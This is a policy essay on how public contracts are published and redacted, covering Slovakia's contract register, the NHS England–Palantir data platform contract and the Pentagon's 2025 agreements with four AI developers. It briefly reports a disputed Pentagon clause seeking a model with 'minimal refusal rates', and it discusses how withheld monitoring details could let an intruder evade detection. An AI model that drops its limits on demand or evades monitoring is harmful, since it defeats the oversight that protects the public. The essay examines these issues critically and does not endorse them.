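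Some officials also told the evaluators that automatic publication took less time than answering requests one by one. Slovakia still relies on requests for information other than contracts. Under a 2024 amendment, which parliament adopted after a presidential veto, a public body can charge for an "exceptionally extensive" search and shelve the request if the person neither pays nor objects within seven days. Dolíhalová and Úradník (2026), in *Amendment to the Information Act in the Slovak Republic*, criticise the law for not defining such a search. Someone who reads a contract for a scoring tool and then requests the tool's test results may have to pay for the search.

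The evaluation's most impressive figures are on competition. The share of government tenders with a single bidder fell from more than half in 2010 to a third by 2014. The average number of bidders rose from 1.6 to 3.7. The share of purchases that officials made directly or through restricted contests fell from 21% to under 4%.

It is hard to know how much of this is due to publication, because the evaluation compares Slovakia with its own past and much else had changed. A government elected on promises of clean contracting took office in July 2010 and replaced hundreds of officials. In April 2011 it made electronic auctions compulsory for large contracts, raised the minimum number of firms that a buyer must invite to a restricted tender from five to ten, and required buyers to advertise smaller contracts in an official journal. Any of these changes could have attracted more bidders, even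 if nobody read the published contracts.

The evaluators also found that the register was incomplete. They checked almost 1,100 contracts of municipalities and state-owned companies, and nearly a fifth were missing something, often an annex. A third were not machine-readable, and some contracts changed or disappeared without notice. A missing annex is a serious problem in a data contract because the personal data is often listed there.

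### Evidence from three countries

Adam, Fazekas and Tóth (2020), in *Measuring the benefits of open contracting*, tried to separate the effect of publication from other factors. They matched contracts from before and after reforms in Slovakia, Mexico and Paraguay on characteristics such as value, sector and type of buyer, so that they compared, for example, small building jobs for ministries with others of the same kind.

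| Reform | Period compared | Contracts or tenders without competition | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia: contracts online, 2011 | One year before and after | No significant change in one sample; down 19 percentage points in a narrower one | One or two more bids per contract |
| Mexico: data in the open contracting format, 2017 | Three months before and after | Up 4 to 9 percentage points | Buyers decided 1 to 2.7 days sooner |
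| Paraguay: new procurement portal, 2015 | One year before and after | Up from 48% to 50% | Share of recurring winners up 5% |

The two Slovak results come from two samples that handle the other reforms differently. The broad sample includes nearly all contracts. The narrow one leaves out contracts below €30,000 and buyers who appear only after the reform, which makes the two years more alike but leaves few contracts to compare. In the broad sample, the use of closed procedures fell by 16 percentage points and final prices fell by 1.9 points relative to the buyer's estimate, though the price result was statistically weak. In the narrow sample, neither change was significant. About a third of the contracts had no record of the number of bids.

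Adam and colleagues found that none of the three reforms had a consistent effect in the short term. The Open Contracting Partnership and other supporters of publication helped pay for the study, so hostility to publication is unlikely to explain the result. The result does not prove that publication is useless, because all three countries already published a good deal of procurement data, and a year is little time for journalists and firms to learn to use more. In Mexico, an election period also overlapped with the three months before and after the reform.

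The timing of disclosure may explain part of the result. Adam and colleagues cite *Lights on the Shadows of Public Procurement* (2019), by Monika Bauhr and co-authors including Fazekas, for the point that information about bidding opportunities matters most to firms, which have a motive and the means to act on it. Firms need that information before a contract is awarded, but Slovakia's register mainly publishes contracts after they are signed, when a rival can do little except prepare for the next tender. If this is right, the 2011 requirement to advertise smaller contracts may have done more for competition than the much better-known rule about legal effect. Adam and colleagues also point to research by Paul Lagunes on local public works, where data on contractors' performance mattered when it reached civic groups backed by law enforcement.

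These studies all measure bids, prices and speed, but not whether people could contest a decision or stop a use of their data, which a writer on data justice would want to know. Slovakia's register may have helped people do these things more or less than its effect on bidding suggests.

### Whether publication helps firms collude

The procurement scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells has argued that publishing too much about bids can help suppliers fix prices, and in its guidance on bid rigging the OECD also tells buyers to be careful about what they reveal. Suppose three camera companies agree to take turns winning, with the two losers bidding high, but each is tempted to undercut the others. If a company breaks the agreement and wins, the award notice reveals it. If the losing bids are published too, the companies can also see when one of them bid lower than agreed and still lost, so they can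 punish every breach.

Slovakia is a good place to look for collusion because its procurement office also publishes the losing bids, according to Adam and colleagues. They found more bids and, in one sample, slightly lower prices, which is the opposite of what a new cartel would produce. But cartel members often submit sham bids to make a tender look competitive, so a rise in bids is weak evidence against collusion. The price measure compares the final price with the buyer's own estimate, so it would not reveal overpricing if the buyer based that estimate on inflated published prices. Paraguay's rise in recurring winners is compatible with collusion, but Adam and colleagues suggest that some firms may have been unable to use the new electronic system. They did not design the study to detect cartels, and its results neither confirm nor rule out collusion.

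The objection is strongest where a few suppliers sell a standard product to the same buyers every year. Slovak law already lets the parties withhold the method of calculating unit prices, and a buyer who fears a cartel could also delay publishing the losing bids without delaying the contract.

### Data purchases that the records do not reveal

Contracts in Slovakia's register can be hard to find, which limits its usefulness. Amendments often appear without a link to the original contract, and Transparency International Slovakia and another civic group had to build their own site to make the official documents properly searchable. Purchases of personal data are even harder to find, because a buyer may describe one as a subscription, a software licence or a piece of research.

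Researchers at Utrecht University ran into this problem when they tried to find out what data Dutch public bodies buy from companies. They did the work between August and December 2023, according to the university's *Data for sale*. *Uncovering the purchasing of private sector data by governments*, by Susha, de Wilde de Ligny and colleagues, describes a mapping of cases in which a Dutch public body had bought private-sector data, or related services, to deal with a social problem. The researchers tried to establish what each body had bought, from whom, how and why. Susha released the cases as an open dataset in *Data purchasing by governments in the context of societal challenges*, which gives users' location data as an example of what companies hold.

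The published study, *Data for Sale* (2025), maps the buyers, sellers, types of data and policy areas. It also reports "a serious lack of transparency in government reporting on data purchasing". The map therefore includes only the purchases that the researchers could find, and it cannot be used to estimate the total number. A gap might mean that a ministry buys no data or that it reports its purchases badly.

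In December 2022 the Dutch government promised to publish specific categories of procurement data, and its *Open procurement data in the Netherlands* (2024) evaluates how far publication had progressed. But residents cannot learn from categories such as the supplier's name or the contract's value that a purchase includes the movements of their phones. Slovakia's rule would not solve this either, because it requires the parties to publish the text but not to label it. A required field stating whether a contract transfers personal data, and about whom, would take a buyer a minute to fill in and would let a researcher find in an afternoon what took the Utrecht team months.

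Such a field would not cover intelligence agencies. interface's *Governance of data purchases by European intelligence agencies* compares the law in the Netherlands, Britain, Germany and the United States and finds that none has a coherent statute governing purchased data from acquisition to deletion and reporting. It recommends that regulators control these purchases before an agency signs the contract, even when the agency is only testing a company's new technology.

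## The NHS contract with Palantir

Slovakia's rule gets contracts published online, but the parties still decide how much of the text to black out. In England, redactions led to a long dispute. In December 2023 NHS England, which runs the country's health service, published its 586-page contract with the data company Palantir with 417 pages completely blank.

The contract is for the Federated Data Platform, software that links information hospitals keep in separate systems, such as waiting lists, theatre schedules and discharge plans. When she announced the award, the health secretary, Victoria Atkins, told Parliament that staff were spending time every day on the phone and in meetings to join up this information (Hansard, *Tuesday 21st November 2023*, 2023).

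NHS England received seven bids and scored them 60% on quality, 30% on price and 10% on social value, according to its award notice, *Federated Data Platform and Associated Services* (2023). The notice puts the first term at £182 million and the total at up to £330 million. Neither sum is a commitment, because the NHS pays for what it uses. The notice also lists options to extend the contract by two years, then by one year twice. Palantir already ran an NHS platform from the Covid-19 pandemic. The Good Law Project, a campaign group that brings legal cases, complains that Palantir won that earlier work without open competition and used it as a foothold.

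### The two published versions

According to the trade news site Digital Health, 259 of the 272 pages in the second of the contract's three files were blank. In the December version of NHS England's *FDP Services Agreement*, the clause on protecting personal data has two readable sentences, followed by about three blank pages. Under those two sentences, Palantir is a processor, meaning a company that handles data on someone else's instructions, and may do only the processing listed in a separate agreement. A readable neighbouring clause contains the main prohibition, which bars Palantir from using the data except to provide the service. Patients could not see whether their records could go abroad or what Palantir had to do after a breach.

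A spokesman told Digital Health that NHS England was still working on the redactions because of the contract's size and complexity, commercial sensitivities and data security. In February 2024 the Good Law Project began legal action. It argued in *We're taking legal action to uncover Palantir's blanked-out contract* (2024) that government policy requires public bodies to give reasons for redactions, and that NHS England had given none.

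NHS England's lawyers then gave a different explanation. In a letter of 26 February, which the group quotes in *NHS signed Palantir contract* (2024), they wrote that NHS England was still agreeing some provisions with its suppliers in mid-December. It had redacted the personal data clause and the schedules because they were "still subject to commercial negotiation", although it had signed the contract on 22 November. The Good Law Project believes that negotiating after an award is unlawful and unfair to the losing bidders. No court considered the redactions before NHS England replaced the document, so the legal question is open. The practical objection is stronger, because a buyer that has already announced the winner has little bargaining power left.

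NHS England published a fuller version on 21 March 2024. Digital Health's *NHSE to republish Palantir patient data contract with fewer redactions* (2024) reports that NHS England said it had always planned to do so. In January, however, it had said only that more "may be made available, if appropriate". Through the legal letter, campaigners obtained at least a commitment to publish and a rough date.

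The republished *FDP Services Agreement* (2023) includes the personal data clause in full. Palantir needs written consent to send personal data outside the UK or to let another company process it. It must report a data loss within 24 hours, allow audits, and delete or return the data when the agreement ends if the NHS tells it to. Patients cannot enforce these terms under the contract, because another clause allows only the parties and, with NHS England's permission, certain beneficiaries to do so. Patients would have to rely on data protection law.

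The later version is not more open in every respect, as a comparison of the two texts shows.

| Part of the contract | December 2023 | March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Palantir's duties over personal data | Two sentences, then blank | Readable |
| NHS England's liability for certain staff claims | Readable: unlimited | Withheld |
| Palantir's liability for data breaches | Readable that an annual cap applies; amount blank | Cap and amount both withheld |
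| Palantir's liability for wilful default | Blank | Partly readable: a limit of 150% rises to 200% |
| Reason for each cut | None | A section of the Freedom of Information Act |

Some of the wording changed too, although both versions are dated 22 November 2023. Under the December version, Palantir could do only the processing listed in a separate agreement. Under the March version, it could process data on the terms of the clause "or" such an agreement, which seems looser. The clause on transparency also no longer required Palantir to comply with an "FOI Policy". These changes are small, and only readers who had kept the first version could spot them, but they are consistent with the lawyers' account of a contract that was still changing after it was signed.

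NHS England still withholds the whole schedule in which Palantir describes its technical solution. It also withholds the amounts of the liability caps and the names of most officials and company staff on the boards that oversee the work. A separate schedule in NHS England's *FDP Services Agreement* lists what the two sides consider commercially sensitive. Prices stay on the list until five years after the contract ends, and implementation milestones for three years. NHS England evidently did not treat the list as binding, because the list also covers risk ratings but the next schedule prints the rating of all four subcontractors, which is "G" in each case.

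The Good Law Project said in *A win in the fight for transparency over Palantir's NHS data contract* (2024) that, even with the clause public, patients could not tell how the platform might use identifiable records as it developed. NHS England had not yet completed the impact assessment it needed before adding any patient records. Contracts in general have this limit. Here, the personal data clause sets out how Palantir must behave, but other documents determine which records it handles and why.

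In November 2023 NHS England hired IQVIA, a health data company, under a companion contract to protect personal data with "privacy enhancing technology", which it describes in *Procurement* as a standard way to support safe access to data. The technology was to be used first on the platform. NHS England blanked out about three-quarters of this contract as well, including the section on personal data. The Good Law Project also cited a 2020 warning by the doctor and academic Ben Goldacre that IQVIA could collect and sell NHS hospital data while restricting the NHS's own access to the collated version. NHS England republished this contract with fewer redactions in March 2024 too.

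### When UK law allows commercial secrecy

Most of the remaining redactions were made under section 43 of the Freedom of Information Act 2000. It exempts trade secrets and information whose release would harm, or would be likely to harm, anyone's commercial interests, including those of the public body. An authority that relies on the second ground has to identify whose interests are at risk and explain how releasing the specific information would harm them. The risk must be real, and it often fades as prices and plans go out of date.

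Section 43 is subject to the public interest test, so even an authority that proves harm may withhold the information only if the case for secrecy outweighs the case for release. If the two are equal, it must release the information. Someone who disagrees with a refusal can ask the authority to review it and then complain to the Information Commissioner, who can order disclosure. Either side can appeal to a tribunal.

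NHS England applied these exemptions while editing a document for publication, so it made the first judgement alone. The contract gives it the final say over redactions after consulting Palantir. In the contract, NHS England also states that publication normally serves the public interest and promises to exclude material only in "exceptional circumstances". But the promise does not cover anything NHS England considers exempt under the Act, or anything on the list of commercially sensitive information. When NHS England excludes something, the contract requires it to explain why to Palantir, but not to the public.

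Section 43 applies more clearly to some redactions than to others. Details of Palantir's technical solution could help a competitor at the next tender, though it is hard to believe that every sentence of the schedule would. On the public interest test, the case for releasing the cap on liability for data breaches looks stronger. If Palantir lost patient records, the cap would determine how much the NHS could recover and how much taxpayers would have to cover. Palantir could argue that other customers would demand the same terms, but the figure would not disclose how the software works, and patients have an obvious interest in knowing whether the company would lose much from a breach.

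The Procurement Act 2023, in force since 24 February 2025, sets its own limits on what buyers may redact from the larger contracts they must publish. A buyer may withhold information to safeguard national security, or because the information is commercially sensitive and there is an "overriding" public interest in withholding it. The Act defines commercially sensitive information much as section 43 of the Freedom of Information Act does, covering trade secrets and likely harm to commercial interests, but "overriding" means that the public interest in withholding must more than slightly outweigh the interest in disclosure.

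The Act does not cover the Palantir contract, which NHS England awarded under the Public Contracts Regulations 2015. It would probably have helped, because NHS England defended its first version partly by saying that it had met a 30-day deadline. The Act usually allows 90 days, which would have left more time to finish the redactions and the negotiations. But some contracts are still hard to obtain under the Act. In January 2026 the Ministry of Defence (2026) announced a new agreement with Palantir and said it could supply a redacted copy 90 days after the award, but only on request, so readers have to know about the notice to get one.

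### The arguments over Palantir and the platform

NHS England defends the contract mainly on the grounds that it keeps control. Its *Contract explainer* says Palantir's only right is to provide the service to NHS users. The company cannot market NHS data, even in anonymised form, or use it to train an AI model. The data stays in the UK, and the NHS owns the material it commissions, though Palantir keeps the rights to Foundry, its underlying product. The explainer adds that in July 2025 the platform was among the 14% of major government programmes rated green, meaning they were on track.

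Palantir considers much of the opposition political. Waddell reports in *Sold on data* that the company's UK head, Louis Mosley, has accused critics of "putting ideology over patient care". In the contract, Palantir consents in advance to publication with exempt material removed, so NHS England is mainly responsible for the 417 blank pages.

The Good Law Project says it supports the platform's aims, and its argument for openness is partly practical. In a poll commissioned by the Doctors' Association UK, 48% of people said they would be likely to opt out if a private company held their data, and opt-outs on that scale would make the data much less useful. The poll came from a critic of the deal, and poll answers are a poor guide to how many people will actually opt out. Still, the NHS needs patients' trust, which gives it a reason to publish the protections it has negotiated. Hiding the personal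 data clause for three months made it look worse than it was, since the text, once readable, contained little that seems embarrassing to either side.

Other critics doubt that the platform works. Foxglove, a group that campaigns on technology and justice, says NHS England admitted in 2026 that it could not show "cause and effect" between the platform and the benefits it had reported. Settling the question requires comparing waiting lists and operations at hospitals that use the software with those at hospitals that do not. Better disclosure of the contract could not have settled it.

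### The break clause and the 2026 decision

By 2026 the argument had moved from the redactions to whether Palantir should keep the contract. Pulse reported that in an April debate the health minister, Zubir Ahmed, said the break clauses were there to allow an evaluation, and that the government would need to consider other providers if they could do the job better. In June a parliamentary committee called Palantir's role an "unacceptable point of weakness" and urged ministers to end the contract, according to BNN Bloomberg's *UK reviewing Palantir's NHS contract amid pressure to use break clause* (2026). Liz Kendall, the technology minister, said the health secretary was reviewing every aspect of the contract.

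"Break clause" is a slightly misleading name. Under the published terms, the contract ends after the first term unless NHS England extends it with at least 90 days' notice. NHS England can also end it at any other time, but then it owes Palantir a termination payment, which it does not owe if the term runs out. The 2023 notice gives the end of the first term as 15 February 2027, which would make 17 November 2026 the last day to extend. NHS England now says the term ends in March, which would move the deadline into December.

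On 6 November campaigners learned from a Financial Times report that a review had found it impractical to replace Palantir within four months. In Foxglove's reply, *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir's NHS contract*, Hegarty (2026) called the four-month claim "nonsense" and cited a contract schedule that obliges Palantir to provide support for up to 24 months after the contract ends. The lawyers' letter had listed the schedules among the redacted parts, so the republication probably made this argument possible.

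The exit schedule in NHS England's *FDP Services Agreement* largely supports Hegarty. Palantir would have to keep the service going while a successor took over, so the NHS did not need a replacement by February. But NHS England had to request this help at least four months before the contract expired. For a 15 February expiry, that deadline had passed three weeks before Hegarty wrote, while a March expiry would have left a little time. NHS England could still have obtained the help by serving a termination notice, but that risked triggering the termination payment. Palantir would also charge for the help, at rates in a separate exit plan it had to draw up. That plan should contain a timetable and a capped estimate of the cost, so it would be a better test of the ministers' claim than the contract, but publishing the contract does not make the plan public.

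Hegarty also accused ministers of being ignorant of the contract. This is less convincing, because Karin Smyth, a health minister, had described the exit schedule to Parliament in July 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2025).

On 16 November the health minister James Frith told MPs that the contract would run for two more years, to 2029, and called the extension "a bridge, not the destination". *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026) reports that a new tender will begin in the second half of 2027 and take about 18 months. The tender will favour open standards and leave more room for British technology, but foreign firms may bid. Frith did not say whether Palantir could bid. Palantir welcomed the decision as "good news for patients and for the NHS". Foxglove claimed some credit for the promised tender, but said in *Government announces FDP contract to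 end in 2029* (Hegarty, 2026) that the extension looked like the lock-in it had warned about for years.

On that timetable, the NHS would choose a supplier between about January and June 2029, near or after the end of the extended contract. Moving hospitals to a new system will take longer, so NHS England may well need either the exit schedule or one of the two remaining one-year options.

### Whether the terms affected the outcome

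Most of the pressure on ministers did not depend on knowing what the contract said. In November 2025, MPs on the science and technology committee asked why the NHS relied on Palantir instead of British companies, according to Digital Health's *MPs call for NHS to rely on UK tech firms* (2025). *Nine reasons why the NHS should ditch Palantir* (Colbert and Chowdhury, 2026) begins with company co-founder Peter Thiel's hostility to the health service. Novara Media's *UK Government to Extend Palantir's NHS Contract by Two Years* (2026) reported that Amnesty International objected to the company's work for the Israeli military. Frith's promises about open standards, British suppliers and avoiding dependence on a single technology address the complaints about reliance on one American company, but not the personal data clause that campaigners had fought to see.

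The most useful information for campaigners was the length of the first term and the options to extend, which NHS England had never hidden. Both were in the award notice, so MPs and campaigners knew years ahead when ministers would have to decide, unlike the Chicago residents who missed the early ShotSpotter extension. The exit schedule gave Foxglove a good argument, but it came late and did not change the decision. Ministers extended the contract for roughly the period that the exit support could have covered, without committing to replace Palantir.

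An earlier disclosure may have had more effect on what Palantir can do with patients' data. In 2020, under threat of legal action, the government gave Foxglove and the news site openDemocracy its contracts for a Covid-19 data store. Computer Weekly reported that, according to openDemocracy, the contracts had originally allowed companies including Palantir and the AI firm Faculty to train their models on NHS data and profit from it. Government lawyers said a later amendment had fixed the problem in Faculty's contract, but they did not release the amendment. The current arrangement bans such training, possibly in part because of that episode, although officials might have insisted on the ban anyway.

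The remaining secrecy could affect the next tender. The exit schedule lets NHS England show potential successors a good deal of confidential information about the service, but not Palantir's prices or costs. If the contract ends in 2029, the prices will stay on the list of sensitive information until 2034. Rival firms will have to bid without seeing these prices, and if Palantir is allowed to compete, it will be the only bidder that knows what the NHS has been paying for each part of the service.

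## The Pentagon's contracts with four AI developers

In 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which develop some of the most advanced AI models. The department did not publish the contracts, whereas NHS England published its Palantir contract, with some pages blank, within weeks of signing it. A news outlet sued for the Pentagon contracts, and the public first learned many of their terms in September 2026. By then the department had fallen out with Anthropic over what a new contract should allow.

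### What the department announced

The first award, to OpenAI, appeared in the department's daily list of new contracts in June 2025. It was worth up to $200 million and covered prototypes in "warfighting and enterprise domains". The list gave few other details, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for ‘frontier AI’ projects*. OpenAI's examples were mild, such as improving health care for service members and supporting cyber defence. A spokesperson said all uses had to comply with company policies, which banned using its tools to develop or use weapons.

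On 14 July the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to all four companies. Each award had a ceiling of $200 million, the most the department could spend, not a promise to spend that much. According to CDAO (2025), the companies would develop "agentic AI workflows", in which software carries out a series of steps towards a goal. The announcement did not list what the companies had to deliver or any limits on how the military could use the technology.

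Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety engineer and chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, doubted that there had been time for proper testing. In comments that the institute republished, she said that tests and risk assessments usually take much longer than these awards had taken. She also noted that the department had recently halved its operational testing office. Outsiders could not see what testing the contracts required, so she had to argue from the timetable and public test results.

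### What the lawsuit brought out

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages that the American news site obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The pages include the 2025 agreements with all four companies and some later amendments, many of them heavily redacted.

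The agreements cover exchanges of information as well as software. A clause in all four lets the department give the companies test data for military uses, briefings on operations and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies comment on those plans and brief officials on how their models perform and where the technology is heading. Google was also to brief the department on adversaries' AI tactics and run seminars on responsible AI. Leslie and colleagues would call this agenda-setting power, because the companies help shape the strategy under which officials will buy their next products.

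The companies must also forecast the risks of their own future models. Khlaaf told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest, and that the forecasts so far have offered little evidence and favoured speculative dangers that suit the industry. The department can run its own tests, so it may not rely on the companies alone. But the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, has questioned whether the department can get the data it needs to check proprietary systems.

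Later amendments added deliverables, but the government redacted the descriptions of them, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. An amendment dated 27 February 2026 covers OpenAI's move onto classified networks. It provides for company engineers to work alongside the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations. The government redacted all of the amendment's "System Oversight" section.

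One of the released clauses may never have been in force. A version of OpenAI's contract numbered P00003 calls for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning it seldom turns down a military request. OpenAI says that the department proposed this wording in a draft, that the company rejected it and that the signed contract does not contain it. The department also says that the document was a draft. But *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that The Intercept had requested only signed contracts and that none of the released documents was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, then told the reporters hours later to disregard the confirmation. Only the signed text could settle the matter. By OpenAI's own account, the department did ask for such a model, and the public would probably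 not have learned this without the lawsuit.

### What outsiders could check about the Anthropic dispute

In early 2026 the Pentagon was asking for the right to put OpenAI's technology to "all lawful uses", according to *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026). Such a term prevents a company from imposing its own restrictions. Anthropic insisted on banning mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*.

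On 27 February President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. The government also barred defence contractors from doing business with it. Anthropic sued, and Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the measures were unlawful retaliation for protected speech, according to MLex's *Trump administration actions against Anthropic 'illegal and baseless,' US judge rules* (2026). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the government's record justifying the measures as "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon may still lawfully choose another vendor, MeriTalk reported.

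Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, said after the ruling that Anthropic was still designated a supply chain risk (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*). Officials expected to move all classified AI work off the company's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

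Throughout the dispute, both sides and their rivals made claims about contracts that outsiders could not read. The released pages allowed outsiders to check some of these claims. They confirmed that Anthropic had agreed in 2025 to build prototypes for purposes including warfighting and intelligence, so it was not objecting to military work in general. The agreements also mention refining models for "autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI and war, told The Intercept that this casts doubt on the companies' supposed red lines. But Anthropic had objected only to fully autonomous weapons, and an autonomous system could be a supply drone or a program that defends a network, so the phrase alone does not show inconsistency.

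OpenAI had said that its classified contract gave better guarantees than earlier agreements, "including Anthropic's original contract", partly because security-cleared OpenAI staff would stay involved. The February amendment confirms that engineers would work with the military, but The Intercept describes their job as helping officials set up and use the system, which is different from having the power to stop a particular use. Readers cannot compare OpenAI's guarantees with Anthropic's while the oversight section is blank. The released xAI and Google documents have no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network agreements when it published.

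OpenAI says its signed agreement bars the use of its tools for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and making high-stakes automated decisions. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept (2026) in March that he did not believe the contract prevented Pentagon spy agencies, such as the National Security Agency, from using the tools. Both Carson and The Intercept have reasons to be critical, since Anthropic helps to fund a political group that Carson co-founded and The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright. The public needs to see the contract's clauses to judge who is right. Anthropic, Google and xAI did not comment on their contracts.

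Even the full text of the contract would not show how officers used the software, which is the most serious question. Answering it would take military records. The Wall Street Journal reported that US forces used Anthropic's model to identify targets in Iran despite Hegseth's ban. According to The Intercept, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asked whether the company's tools had played a part in a strike that killed 120 schoolchildren. He said he did not know, although he could presumably read the whole contract.

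### The Freedom of Information Act and *Argus Leader*

Anyone may request a record from a US federal agency under the Freedom of Information Act. The agency must release it unless one of nine exemptions applies, and even then must release any part it can reasonably separate from the exempt material. A requester can sue over a refusal or a long delay. The judge then reviews the matter without deferring to the agency's decision, and the agency must justify what it withheld.

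Exemption 1 covers information that officials have properly classified under a presidential order. Under President Obama's 2009 order, the information must belong to a listed category, such as military plans or weapons systems. An authorised official must also decide that its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to describe the damage. The order forbids classifying information to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment. These rules limit what officials can classify, but judges seldom overrule officials on how much damage a release would do.

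Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and any confidential commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from outside the government. For decades, courts generally held that information companies had to submit was confidential only if its release would probably cause them substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information in future. The Supreme Court abandoned that approach in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), after a South Dakota newspaper asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received in food stamp payments. The court held, by six votes to three, that information can be confidential without proof of substantial competitive harm. It is confidential at least where its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. The court did not decide whether the assurance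 is required.

Before 2019, to withhold the daily rate an AI company charged for its engineers, the Pentagon would usually have had to explain how a competitor could use the rate to take business from the company. Now it can begin by pointing out that the company keeps its rates private and that officials promised to do the same. The ruling therefore gives weight to a promise of secrecy that may suit both the company and the department, although neither represents the people who want to read the contract.

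Exemption 4 covers only information that an agency obtained from outside, so it is a poor fit for a demand that the department wrote itself, as OpenAI says it did with "minimal refusal rates". Under a 2016 amendment, an agency must also reasonably foresee harm to an interest that the exemption protects in order to withhold information. The newspaper's request was too old for the amendment to apply. A federal appeals court in New York has since held that harm to the company's commercial or financial interests is enough, which restores part of the old test in a weaker form. Neither exemption has the public interest test that applies to commercial secrets in Britain, so if a judge finds that one of them applies, the public's need to know cannot outweigh it.

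### A contract outside the usual rules

The department used a prototype other transaction agreement for OpenAI, and Maginative's *Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI just scored the DoD’s Biggest AI Deal Yet* describes all four deals as other transactions. Congress created these agreements so that the department could pay for research and prototypes without following most of the ordinary purchasing rules. They are meant to speed up the work and attract companies that would not accept those rules.

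For an ordinary contract of this size, the department would usually have to advertise the purchase beforehand. If it skipped competition, it would have to write a justification and normally publish it within 14 days of the award. Other transactions are exempt from both requirements, although Congress tells the department to use competition as far as practicable. The law also exempts companies' proposals from freedom of information requests for five years, along with business plans and technical information they submit in confidence. The signed agreement is still open to requests, so The Intercept could sue for it. American law has no general rule like Slovakia's that would have required the text to be published online. The department also does not have to list individual systems in the AI inventories that civilian agencies publish.

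If the department chose a company competitively for a prototype and the prototype succeeds, it can award that company a larger production contract without a new competition. OpenAI's spokesperson said its agreement was designed with such a follow-on in mind. Anyone who waits for the production contract before looking into the deal may therefore find no tender to read.

One expert told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) that these agreements cut red tape but are also ideal for arranging "sweetheart deals". *The Pentagon awarded $350M to a firm tied to a senior DOD official* (Davis and Faturechi, 2026) describes a recent example outside AI, a $281 million no-bid consulting deal that the department set up as an other transaction. Experts were shocked by its size. Consulting is very different from the experimental technology that usually justifies the looser rules.

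### Which details could help an adversary

The national security argument for secrecy applies to some parts of these contracts much better than to others.

| Item | Status | Could disclosure help an adversary? |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and spending ceilings | Announced | Hardly; they show the scale of the effort but not how anything works |
| Seminars, exercises and exchanges of information | Released in general terms | Hardly; the scenarios or briefings themselves could |
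| Engineers at military commands | Released | Slightly; names and postings would help a spy much more |
| Request for "minimal refusal rates" | Released, disputed | Slightly; it gives no means of attacking the model |
| Descriptions of added deliverables | Withheld | Some could, such as a tool for a particular operation; broad categories could not |
| "System Oversight" section | Withheld | Details of monitoring could; rules on who supervises the system probably could not |

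The oversight section is the hardest to judge. If it explains which activity triggers an alert, an intruder could use it to avoid detection. It may also specify who reviews the military's use of the model, whether OpenAI can suspend access and what happens after a breach. A foreign army would gain little from those terms, but Americans would learn whether anyone can enforce the restrictions that OpenAI advertises. Since the law requires agencies to release whatever they can separate from sensitive material, redacting the whole section is justified only if nearly every sentence is sensitive or inseparable from such material.

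Officials could argue that even the restrictions are useful to an enemy. If a person must approve every strike, for example, an enemy might jam the link to that person. But OpenAI has already announced its restrictions, so an enemy would learn little more from the exact wording. The wording matters far more to the American public. A former Pentagon official told The Intercept that OpenAI's caveats about "intentional" surveillance were worryingly unclear, and readers need the whole clause to know how much surveillance the word allows.

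A better argument for secrecy is that adversaries can piece together details that look harmless on their own. This is a good reason to withhold a list of sites, networks and software versions. But taken further, it would justify withholding almost anything, so it matters that officials must be able to describe the damage they expect from disclosure.

### The Palantir memo

On 4 August 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg approved a one-page memo titled "Funding Palantir". The memo directed officials to provide up to $243.9 million for the company's services by 31 March 2027, and to look for further funding to the end of 2028. The public learned of it because a source told the technology site The Register, and reporters at other outlets saw copies.

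Feinberg credited Palantir with helping the department understand delays in making and maintaining munitions. The memo did not specify which products the department would buy or which budget would pay for them, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo*. It also gave none of the legal reasons for buying without competition, such as urgency or the lack of another supplier, as Defense One's *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* points out. About half of the $3.2 billion in federal contract commitments Palantir has received since 2024 came without competition.

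The department called the memo "standard practice" and said it had sent similar ones about other companies, but it declined to give DefenseScoop any examples. Palantir did not comment.

The memo is an instruction to find money, not yet a contract, and it does not prove that anyone broke the law. Greg Williams of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said it could be read as a request for ideas, but thought the lack of any mention of competition suggested that officials either did not know the requirement or saw no need to repeat it. The Next Web's *A Pentagon memo tells staff to spend $244m with Palantir* calls the memo a draft, but DefenseScoop says Feinberg issued it.

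The Next Web says to watch for the written justification that a contracting officer must sign before a no-bid award. That is the right document for a new contract, but Palantir also has an Army agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Officials can generally place orders within the scope of an existing single-supplier contract without another competition, so if they used that agreement, there might be no new justification to publish.

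## What vendors disclose when US cities ask: the GovAI FactSheet

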